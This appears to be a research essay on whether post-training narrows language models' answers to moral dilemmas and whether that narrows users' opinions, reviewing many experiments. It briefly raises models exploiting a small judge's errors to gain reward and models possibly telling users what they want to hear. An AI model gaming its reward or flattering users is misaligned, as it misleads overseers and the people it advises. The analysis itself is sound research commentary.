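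The design exaggerates the loss in one respect, though, because it asks for the best solution in one sentence, which leaves room for only one or two ideas. An adviser who thinks renewables are the best option should say so every time, but might also discuss nuclear power and social change if she had a page. The study shows which ideas models put first, which matters if people read only the first suggestion, but it can't show which ideas a full answer would leave out. Peter and colleagues also say that a base model is no guide to whether a topic is valid. They cite climate policy research to argue that the lost topics matter, but accept that some exclusions may be desirable.

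### The missing test

None of these studies asked people who disagree about a question whether the lost answers were defensible. Researchers could do this by applying the Olmo 3 split to contested questions and sorting answers by whether those people find them defensible, rather than by whether they are right.

The researchers would first sample many more replies. A view found in 1% of the base model's replies has a 15% chance of appearing in a sample of 16 and a 95% chance in a sample of 300. They would put each question to the base model in several natural settings, such as an advice column and a forum thread, because a single setting could favour one kind of answer. They would then list every verdict in the replies, with the main reason for it, and find the positions that became much rarer after training.

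Next, the researchers would rewrite each lost position in a few plain sentences of about the same length, so that judges didn't mark down a view for the base model's clumsy prose. People on opposing sides would judge every position without knowing which model it came from. The researchers would ask them to identify any error of fact or reasoning in the position, not to say whether they agreed with it.

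Opponents' judgments of a position would count most, because opponents have every reason to look for faults that supporters tend to overlook. If most people who think you should stay silent about the friend can find no error in the case for reporting her, that case is very probably defensible. Some opponents will claim errors that aren't there, so independent checkers would have to examine each claim. The researchers could also include a few arguments with known mistakes on each side, to see whether judges catch them as often in their own side's arguments as in the other's.

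Suppose the base model takes ten positions on the friend and training removes six. Two of the six misstate the benefit rules and one addresses a different problem. The other three are to report her because other claimants bear the cost, to warn her that you will report her unless she stops, and to ask a welfare adviser without giving her name. If opponents find no error in these three, half of the lost positions were defensible. The researchers should also weight positions by how often the base model gave them, since these three positions might account for most of the lost replies or hardly any.

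They would then have to check the trained model's longer answers. If those answers still set out the case for reporting the friend, the model has dropped a verdict but kept the reasons for it, much as Lake and colleagues' results suggest. If the longer answers omit that case too, training has erased a defensible view in the sense critics mean. They would also need answers written by people, because comparing the trained model with the base model can't reveal a view that the base model never gave.

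The test would be affordable. With 50 questions, ten lost answers to each and ten judges from each side, it would need 10,000 judgements, about a twentieth of the number that Stray and colleagues collected for their study of political neutrality. It should also include some settled questions, such as whether to humiliate a child for spilling milk. Opponents of a lost answer to a settled question should be able to say what is wrong with it, so a panel that passed most of these answers would be too lenient to trust on the other questions.

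## Is the answer that survives better supported than its rivals?

A defensible view can still be weaker than its rival. If an assistant always recommends silence about the friend who kept claiming housing benefit, the reasons may favour silence and the assistant may have learned this in training. Or silence may have coincided with something else that earned reward, such as a gentle tone. The replies would look the same either way, so researchers can only distinguish these explanations indirectly, by changing the training or the dilemma and checking whether the verdict changes when it should.

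### Five training methods on one set of dilemmas

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* provides some of the most direct evidence for the defenders' side. Zhang and colleagues expected moral dilemmas to favour training methods that preserve variety, because such dilemmas often have several acceptable answers. They trained two models, the base model Qwen2.5-7B-Base and the already post-trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on MoReBench, the set of dilemmas with expert-written marking criteria. MoReBench has a public set of practical dilemmas and a theory set, in which the model must reason within a named ethical theory such as utilitarianism or care ethics.

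Four of the five training methods (PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO) maximise average reward. The fifth, FlowRL, is designed to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(c × reward), where c is a constant. The optimum under a KL penalty has the same form, except that it uses 1/β instead of c and multiplies by the starting model's probability for each answer. Because FlowRL's formula leaves out that probability, two answers with equal rewards should become equally common, even if the starting model strongly favoured one.

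Using GPT-5 to mark every training answer would have cost too much, so the team trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate its marks. This small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the public set and 69% of the theory set. Scores can run from −1 to 1, and these are the results for a single reply:

| Training method | Public set, Qwen | Public set, Llama | Theory set, Qwen | Theory set, Llama |
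|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

DAPO beat FlowRL in every column, and again when the team averaged eight replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training a model on moral questions does not inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

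To explain the result, they took 500 high-reward answers to each of several questions and plotted the answers' embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas formed one tight cluster. They infer that good moral answers concentrate around a few ethically appropriate approaches, so a method that seeks only the highest reward loses little. If they are right, answers to moral questions narrow largely because the method finds the better ones.

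### Winning on average reward

Neither kind of method consistently scored higher. FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every setting, but its results against REINFORCE++ were mixed. With Qwen on the public set, DAPO scored 0.13 higher than GRPO and 0.07 higher than FlowRL. Engineering differences among the reward-maximising methods therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between maximising reward and preserving variety. The two effects are hard to separate because FlowRL is the only method in the comparison that preserves variety.

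Average reward is also what a maximiser is built to raise. Suppose two replies about the friend earn rewards of 0.70 and 0.60. A perfect maximiser always gives the first and averages 0.70. With c at 10, FlowRL would ideally give the first reply 73% of the time and the second 27%, for an average of 0.67. Keeping the second reply lowers the average by 0.03, whether or not the added variety is worth having. A fairer test would also count how many distinct, well-argued resolutions appear among each model's eight replies.

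The scores are open to some doubt because the paper does not say whether GPT-5 or the small judge marked the final answers. If the small judge did, some of the improvement on the theory set may come from models learning to exploit its mistakes, since it disagreed with GPT-5 on almost a third of that set.

The clustering is weaker evidence than the scores. It covers only six cases, and t-SNE maps can distort both the size of clusters and the distance between them. Embeddings can also miss the difference between opposite verdicts, so a tight cluster could contain both. The map also depends on which model wrote the 500 answers, because a model that tends to write similar answers would produce a tight cluster even if the reward allowed many good answers.

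Zhang and colleagues compared replies to one dilemma from models trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL, two from each. A brand has sent a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. All six replies set out the advantages and drawbacks of a positive and an honest review, then recommended some version of an honest, constructive review and a private word with the brand. The paper describes this as considering several perspectives "without substantive diversity".

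FlowRL's replies converged too, so maximising average reward can't be the whole cause. In the blogger's dilemma, the replies may well have converged on the better-supported answer, because misleading readers for one's own career is hard to defend. That makes it a poor guide to the friend's dilemma, where both options have serious arguments behind them. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current way of constructing rewards and say that other rewards need testing.

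### What the marking criteria leave out

Replies with opposite verdicts can both score well on MoReBench, but its criteria can still narrow the considerations that models raise. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, and a relevant point missing from the list adds nothing to the score, so training on that score would not reward a model for making it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give some idea of how much the philosophers' lists omit. They asked 11 models to write criteria for the same dilemmas, then compared the two sets of lists on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers' seemed to contain the most points that the models had missed. Even so, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. They present this as evidence that models reason better about morality than their MoReBench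 scores suggest. It also implies that the reward leaves out many relevant considerations, though Zhu and Lazar used embeddings and GPT-5.4 to identify the unique points, and a relevant point may still be minor.

The wording of the criteria also matters. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the human rubrics did not meet the benchmark's own requirement of generality. When they rewrote those rubrics to comply, models' scores rose by an average of 18.4 points, although the answers and the support for them had not changed. If every answer's score rose equally, training on the new criteria would still favour the same answers, but the average increase doesn't show whether it would. Still, a reward that changes this much with the wording of its criteria is an unreliable guide to which moral answer has the best reasons behind it.

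### Changing the words and changing the reasons

A verdict that rests on reasons should change when the reasons change enough and stay the same when only the wording changes. Varying the reasons and the wording is a better test of well-founded confidence than running one prompt many times, because many things besides good reasons could lead a model to repeat a verdict.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on medical advice in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model, and two physicians reviewed each one. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable options that serve different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against his will or discharging him. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times at temperature 1. For 11 of them, the median entropy of their choices was zero, which means that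 each made the same choice all ten times in at least half the dilemmas.

The team then rewrote the morally loaded sentences for three frontier models. Rerunning the original text changed 3% of choices. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% on average, even when every word in those sentences was different. Reversing the values at stake changed 23%. The 77% of choices that stayed the same aren't necessarily failures, because other facts in the case could still favour the same option. This is reasonably good evidence that the models' consistency depends more on a case's content than on its wording.

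*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports contrary evidence. Retelling Reddit users' conflicts from another point of view changed about the same share of verdicts (24.3%) as reversing the values did in the clinical study. The figures are not directly comparable because the Reddit study used older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let them choose among five verdicts rather than two, which leaves more room for change. Still, 37.9% of the conflicts kept their verdicts through trivial edits but not when the point of view changed, so a test that only swapped words would have missed their instability.

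The layout of the prompt had an even larger effect in some models, although it gives no reason to blame or excuse anyone. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96% of the conflicts, but its verdict changed in 39% of cases when the researchers moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. Claude's verdict changed in only 11%. The rates for ordinary posts are probably lower, because the 100 posts in this comparison were chosen to give equal numbers of four verdicts, including the two most fragile ones.

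Sending only the story, without instructions, changed more than half of the verdicts. Across a larger sample, models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when asked for a verdict first, and in 9% when not asked to judge. A defender could fairly say of this change that a tactful human adviser would also avoid assigning blame unless asked. This is also a reason for caution about studies that force a model to choose a label, because the label may not match the advice a user would get.

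Four models designed to reason before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt format changed. Models agreed with each other on 82% of the conflicts where their written reasoning contained little checking or reconsidering of conclusions, and on 25% of those where it contained the most. The difficulty of a case therefore seems to show in the reasoning, even when the final reply gives one firm verdict.

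### Where people divide

Chandak and colleagues also gave their 50 dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States, who each answered every case once. On a scale where 1 is an even split, the physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to 18 choosing one option and 7 the other. The models' choices did not become more varied on the cases that divided physicians. The correlation between variation in the models' choices and disagreement among physicians averaged −0.005 and was no higher than 0.29 for any model. The models still recommended one option in about 99% of replies when the team stopped telling them to choose.

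These figures show that nobody can use a model's consistency to find out whether a clinical question is contested, since a model is just as consistent when physicians are divided. The models may still be no more rigid than doctors, because a physician who met the same case ten times might also choose the same option every time. An adviser can also repeat a verdict without claiming to be certain of it, and the replies mentioned, on average, 86% of the values that favoured either option.

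The disagreements between models are harder to reconcile with the view that training finds the best-supported answer. Chandak and colleagues used the choices made by models and physicians to estimate how much weight each gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people justly. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Four models, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates depend on physicians' judgements of which values each option serves. When other physicians redid those judgements, the top value changed for six of the 12 models. Each model's distance from the physicians changed less, and GPT 5.2 and Grok 4 were still among the furthest away.

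The Reddit study shows the same pattern in plain verdicts. Pairs of its four models agreed on only 70.8% of conflicts on average, although each model seldom changed its own verdict when rerun. If every conflict has one right verdict, at least one model is wrong whenever two disagree, so the models' average error rate must be at least 14.6%, half the 29.2% disagreement rate. If some conflicts have no single right verdict, a model that always gives the same verdict on them is choosing one of several defensible answers. Either way, a model's consistency is not reliable evidence that its verdict is better than the alternatives.

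Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared how models and people respond to particular kinds of reason. They used 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to gain some benefit, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added one detail that spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into someone close ("hostages" became "your family"). They had 22 models answer each version 60 times, varying the phrasing of the question and the order of the options to cancel out their effects.

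Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, so their verdicts do respond to morally relevant details. Most models responded most strongly to consequences, but in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, consequences had the smallest effect (8.3 points) and closeness the largest (12.2). Respondents were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have made family ties count for more than they would after reflection. A model that differs from people could also have the better judgement.

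Sauter and Schirmer also report that people hesitated where models did not. They counted a dilemma as a close call if between 30% and 70% of answers favoured breaking the rule. By this measure, 60% of the dilemmas were close calls for people, compared with no more than 20% for the Claude 4.5 models and the GPT series. But each person answered only one version of each dilemma, once, so the human figure measures disagreement between people, and 132 people with no doubts could have produced it. The comparison is good evidence that these models do not reproduce a population's division of opinion, but it gives little reason to think they are surer than an individual would be.

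Varied answers did not indicate better judgement either. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct were closely divided on about as many dilemmas as people were, but they leaned the same way as people on only 30% and 35% of the dilemmas, respectively, so much of their variation was probably noise.

Some of the dilemmas contain an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these cases, the added details changed people's answers a great deal but barely changed the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer think the likely cause is training that rewards models for following instructions. The order is addressed to a character in the story, not to the model, so if they are right, the models are answering a moral question out of a habit that was rewarded in other contexts. The study did not test this explanation by comparing models before and after that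 training.

### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement with people shows that a model has found the right reasons, by asking for reasons as well as judgements. It used 500 short items from ETHICS, an older collection of moral judgements, with 100 each on everyday wrongs, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority's judgement on 88% to 89% of items.

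For some items, people and models also picked the principles behind their judgement from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and promise-keeping. The team measured overlap as the number of principles that both parties picked divided by the number that either picked:

| Items | Between two people | Between two of the three leading models | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
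| Duties | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Machidon and colleagues stress the low overlap between people and models, which in their analysis include four smaller open models. But people overlapped with each other only slightly more, so the low overlap mostly reflects how many reasons a moral judgement can have. The more striking result, in the middle column, is that the leading models gave much more similar reasons to one another than people did. Comparing only verdicts would miss this narrowing of considerations.

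The models' reasons were also sometimes less apt. In one item, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty, since stealing a car has no bearing on how to pay a toll. All the models marked it as morally wrong. In another item, someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon says that he walked it yesterday. Several models again chose "morally wrong", although the excuse is only weak. Across the items on duty, the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time, while people most often chose "irrelevant".

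A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and five annotators from Central Europe can't represent humanity. Agreement reached on different grounds can be a good sign. If people who start from promise-keeping and people who start from fairness both conclude that someone should report the friend, the conclusion has more support than either argument gives it alone. Agreement among three models that all start from the same principle adds much less support.

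### How much agreement between models is worth

Statistics offers a way to estimate how much less. Suppose n sources estimate the same thing, the error of each has variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average,

σ² × (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent sources the n correlated ones are worth:

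effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

With 25 models and ρ at 0.8, the effective number is 25/20.2, or about 1.2. Adding more models hardly raises it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. With ρ at 0.2, the same 25 models would count as about 4.3 independent ones. So if several assistants all recommend silence about the friend, a user may have learned little more than she would have from one.

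The ρ in this formula is the correlation between errors. It would be a mistake to insert the similarity scores of about 0.8 from the Artificial Hivemind study, which measure how alike texts are. Machidon and colleagues' figures allow a rougher but more relevant estimate. For yes-or-no judgements, two sources with the same error rate e disagree with probability

2e(1−e)(1−ρ).

The three leading models agreed on 91.2% of the items and disagreed with the human majority on about 11.4%. If the majority is always right, the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is about 0.56, and the three models are worth about 1.4 independent ones. But the majority may sometimes be wrong. All three people thought that someone who sold a customer a nice truck deserves to have the customer recommend the business, while the leading models called this expectation unreasonable. The models may be right about this,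 but the formula counts their answer as a mistake.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a deeper problem with such estimates. Excess agreement depends on how much agreement one expected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent and all questions are equally hard, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model has an independent 60% chance on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now match on 76% of questions. The extra eight percentage points come from the mix of questions, not from a link between the models.

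Jo and colleagues tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice results, one with 72 language models and the other 451. Earlier methods, which accounted for each model's accuracy, had found strong excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for each question's difficulty, much of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues explain that this does not prove the models were independent, because they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a mistaken belief, the question it affects will look hard. OpenAI's models showed almost no excess agreement when analysed alone, and the excess appeared only as other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of agreement, however strong, some set of background factors would make the models look independent.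 The data therefore can't show which factors count as an innocent explanation, so analysts have to decide.

These experiments used questions with right answers, but the same problem is worse for moral questions. If every assistant tells a parent not to humiliate a child for spilling milk, the agreement needs no explanation, because sensible, independent advisers would agree too. The assistants' agreement on staying silent about the friend is suspicious only if such advisers would have disagreed. Comparing the models with people provides a baseline, but someone must then choose which people and decide whether their disagreement reflects a contested question or a common mistake.

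## Do narrowed answers narrow what users think?

If several assistants offer little more variety of opinion than a single adviser would, this affects public opinion only when users adopt the views they read. Discussions of this effect often conflate three claims: that an assistant may change particular people's minds, that it may shift the average view in one direction, and that it may narrow opinion by bringing people's views closer together. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

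Suppose four people rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they favour reporting the friend who kept claiming housing benefit. They then consult an assistant and rate again. The standard deviation measures the spread of their ratings.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Individuals move | 4, 2, 8, 6 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Opinion shifts | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.24 |
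| Opinion shifts and narrows | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 4 | 1.12 |

In the second row everyone has moved two points, but the group looks the same as before. In the third row everyone has moved one point towards silence, and they disagree as much as before. In the last row everyone has moved halfway towards an assistant whose position is 3. The average falls by the same amount as in the third row, but the spread halves.

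Whether a shift in users' views also narrows their range depends on how people respond to the assistant. If each person moves a fraction w of the way from their own view x to the assistant's view a, their new view is (1 − w)x + wa, and the standard deviation shrinks to 1 − w times its old value. If the assistant instead gives an argument that moves everyone equally far in the same direction, the spread stays the same. If some people move away from the assistant's view, the spread can grow.

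### Advice on moral dilemmas

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 people in the United States and asked them to judge either whether to divert a runaway trolley or whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis included only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

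The advice swayed judgements in both dilemmas, and 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the reasons from half of the answers. These are the shares who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
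|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (first study) | 63% | 25% |
| Moral adviser (first study) | 72% | 17% |
| ChatGPT, with reasons (follow-up) | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons (follow-up) | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with reasons (follow-up) | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without reasons (follow-up) | 78% | 19% |

These effects are large, but they would probably be smaller in ordinary life. People who paid little attention to the advice would have been more likely to fail the questions about it and be excluded from the analysis. Each person also made only one judgment, right after reading the advice. Neither study had a group that received no advice.

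Without that group, we can't tell from the figures whether the advice narrowed opinion. Other surveys find that most people object to pushing the stranger, so suppose that 30% would approve without advice. The entropy of their verdicts is then 0.61. If ChatGPT told everyone to push and 70% came to approve, the majority would flip but the entropy would still be 0.61. If it told everyone not to push and 27% approved, the entropy would fall only to 0.58. If it gave half the users each answer, about 48.5% would approve and the entropy would rise to its maximum, 0.69. So the inconsistency that Krügel and colleagues criticised would have kept people divided. By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT no longer took a side on this dilemma. Neither study tested what happens when everyone reads the same neutral answer.

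*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did. Some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors all give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. In the study, 165 participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas. One group joined a video call with six actors and heard four of them answer first. A second group heard answers from a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, and a third heard the same voice add a sentence or two of justification. A control group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers went against common moral norms.

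On an index where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the voice that gave reasons and 1.56 with the voice that gave none. The difference between the actors and the voice that gave reasons was not statistically significant, but with roughly 40 people in each group, that doesn't establish that they were equally influential. The reported tests compare these three groups only with one another, not with the control group, so they don't show how much the voice that gave no reasons influenced people.

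In the actors' group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what the same people wrote privately, compared with 2.6% with the reasoning voice. Venerina and colleagues infer that the voice changed people's minds, while the actors changed only what people said aloud. They may be right, but nobody checked whether the change lasted. It is also unclear why reasons mattered here and not in Krügel's follow-up. Perhaps people need reasons to accept advice that most of them find wrong. Participants who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the machine as soulless or badly trained.

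*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is strongest as evidence of how long a chatbot's influence lasts. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a control chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

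Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at follow-up. Among the 26 people with low ratings for it to raise, the averages were 3.19, 4.44 and 4.67. Ratings in the control condition did not change significantly. Ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly, whether the chatbot had tried to lower or raise them, although the paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks.

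High and low ratings converged, but only because the chatbot was instructed to push each one towards the other side of the scale. A narrowed assistant would instead give the lenient and the strict user the same answer. Extreme ratings also tend to drift back towards the middle when people rate again, and the main control average could hide this because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses ruled out this explanation. The study is therefore decent evidence that a short conversation can shift individuals' ratings for at least two weeks, but it doesn't show whether views across a population would shift or narrow.

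*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) also measured changes in belief. Its 304 participants in the United States marked their view of a claim on a slider from 0% to 100%, read an AI response and moved the slider again, 12 times for factual claims and 12 times for opinions. The AI was as likely to oppose a person's opinion as to support it, so the study could not show opinions shifting in a common direction. The responses were either detailed or sparse, and sounded unsure, moderately confident or certain. Detailed, moderately confident responses changed beliefs most. Responses that sounded certain strengthened or weakened beliefs but reversed fewer of them. This complicates the defence of an assistant that always writes "probably leave it alone, though it's close", because its honest hedge may also make the advice more persuasive.

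### Ordinary conversations about policy

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) ran the most direct test of how ordinary chatbots affect the spread of users' views, in *DeliberationBench*. They assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave, and the rest chatted about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade users. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after chatting.

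Individual ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on US political issues and 1.30 points on rules for chatbots. The average view of a proposal also shifted, and tended to move in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had much the same effect, so switching providers would probably not have prevented the shift.

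Opinion did not narrow, however. The standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on the political issues and 0.10 on the chatbot rules, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew by only 0.03, but it had shrunk by 0.31 in the polls. The experiment is evidence against the idea that one conversation narrows disagreement much, but it doesn't show that chatbots widen disagreement, because the rise in spread was not significantly different from that in the travel group (p = 0.07).

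Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. If they are right, an assistant that gives identical answers to identical prompts could still give different answers to people whose messages reveal different views. The researchers did not measure how similar the models' replies were, and they took their last measurement immediately after the chat, so the experiment can't rule out narrowing from years of use.

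### Writing with an assistant

Narrowing is clearer in what people write. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini and the other 45 no AI. Among those with access, 28 wrote most of the text themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model.

The heavy users' essays clustered tightly in a plot of their embeddings, while essays by people without AI were widely scattered. Neutral essays, as classified by a judging model, were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the control group. People who used the assistant only for reference or advice wrote essays about as varied as the control group's.

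The researchers randomised access to the assistant, but people chose how heavily to use it, which weakens the comparison. Someone with no firm opinion about money might be more willing to hand over the writing, and would have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing the full randomised groups of 55 and 45 people would avoid this problem. The study also classified essays rather than beliefs. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, so some of them may have handed in a neutral essay without changing their opinion.

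A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. Three models revised 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, whereas the students' own revisions varied widely. Some of that shift was in style, but even a request to correct grammar could alter an argument. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. In the corrected version, America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and reap their advantages.

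Even early post-trained models seem to have made people's writing more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early post-trained model. According to *PersonaMail* (2026), the essays written with InstructGPT were more alike in both vocabulary and ideas.

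In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant built on GPT-3 offered to complete their sentences. Writers were much more likely to cover a topic when the assistant raised it, even after the team excluded any text they had accepted directly. In 19 interviews, writers said they evaluated suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, yet felt fully in control.

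A narrow set of considerations could plausibly spread this way, but the researchers had deliberately made the assistant take a side. The same limit applies to an experiment that Sourati and colleagues cite, in which people's survey answers moved towards the bias of a model they had written with. An ordinary assistant might have a weaker effect, or nudge people towards neutrality.

Even if writers keep their opinions, readers see only the text. If a thousand people with varied views on reporting the friend publish similar, neutral posts, their readers will see fewer views than the writers hold. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) tried to observe how opinions spread through text in a network in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They placed 25 statements in a five-by-five grid, 14 saying that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease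 and 11 disputing it. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose one and rewrote it. One network had 200 people, another mixed 100 people with the model Grok-4-Fast, and others had only Grok.

A model scored each statement 1, 0 or −1, and the team measured polarisation as the variance of these scores. Polarisation started at about 0.99 and ended at 0.45 among people, 0.36 on average in the Grok networks and 0.20 in the mixed network, where no statements disputing the claim remained. This fits the worry about narrowing, but the human and mixed networks each ran only once. The 21 Grok runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3 (calculated from the paper's confidence interval). If the other networks are as variable, the difference of 0.25 between the human and mixed networks could easily be chance.

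The instructions matter too, because participants had to choose the answer their group would most likely accept, not the one they believed. When Grok networks were told to give their own opinions instead, polarisation ended at 0.57. The question about red meat is also largely factual, so people could reasonably converge on an answer.

### What the assistant replaces

Comparing people who consult an assistant with people who get no advice measures the assistant's whole effect. But someone who didn't ask an assistant might have searched the web, read a newspaper or talked to a friend. For policy, it is more useful to know whether assistants narrow opinion more than these alternatives do.

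The best-studied comparison is with web search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. Researching an issue with either a chatbot or web search made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that this held even when the chatbots had instructions to be more persuasive. In two national survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found that people who used ChatGPT learned more than people without help, and about as much as people who used Google.

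These trials measured factual knowledge, so their finding that people learned equally from chatbots and search doesn't show that the two leave opinions equally varied. Comparing chatbots with newspapers is harder, because a newspaper also gives all its readers one editorial line, but readers can choose a newspaper that suits them. None of the experiments above included newspapers.

The nearest substitute for a friend is the moral adviser in Krügel's studies, whose influence was about the same as ChatGPT's. Assistants could still affect a population differently from friends, even if the effect on each person is the same, because friends give different people different advice.

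Taking advice brings people's views closer together even when the advisers disagree. In the model from the start of this section, suppose everyone moves 20% of the way towards the advice they get. If they all consult the same assistant, the standard deviation of their views falls by 20%. If each instead consults a randomly chosen person, the new variance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times the old one, so the standard deviation falls by 17.5%.

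Real friends tend to be like-minded, which weakens the narrowing effect. If the correlation between friends' views is 0.5, the variance is multiplied by 0.68 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84, and the standard deviation falls by only about 8%. So an assistant might narrow opinion more than friends do, mainly because it doesn't share each user's leanings. This difference would disappear if the assistant flattered users by agreeing with them.

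Random advisers leave average opinion roughly where it was, because their views balance out, while a single assistant pulls everyone towards its own position. If that position is three points from the average, the average shifts by 0.6 points. In this model, this common shift is the main difference between a shared assistant and a crowd of human advisers.

### Choice, discounting and new arguments

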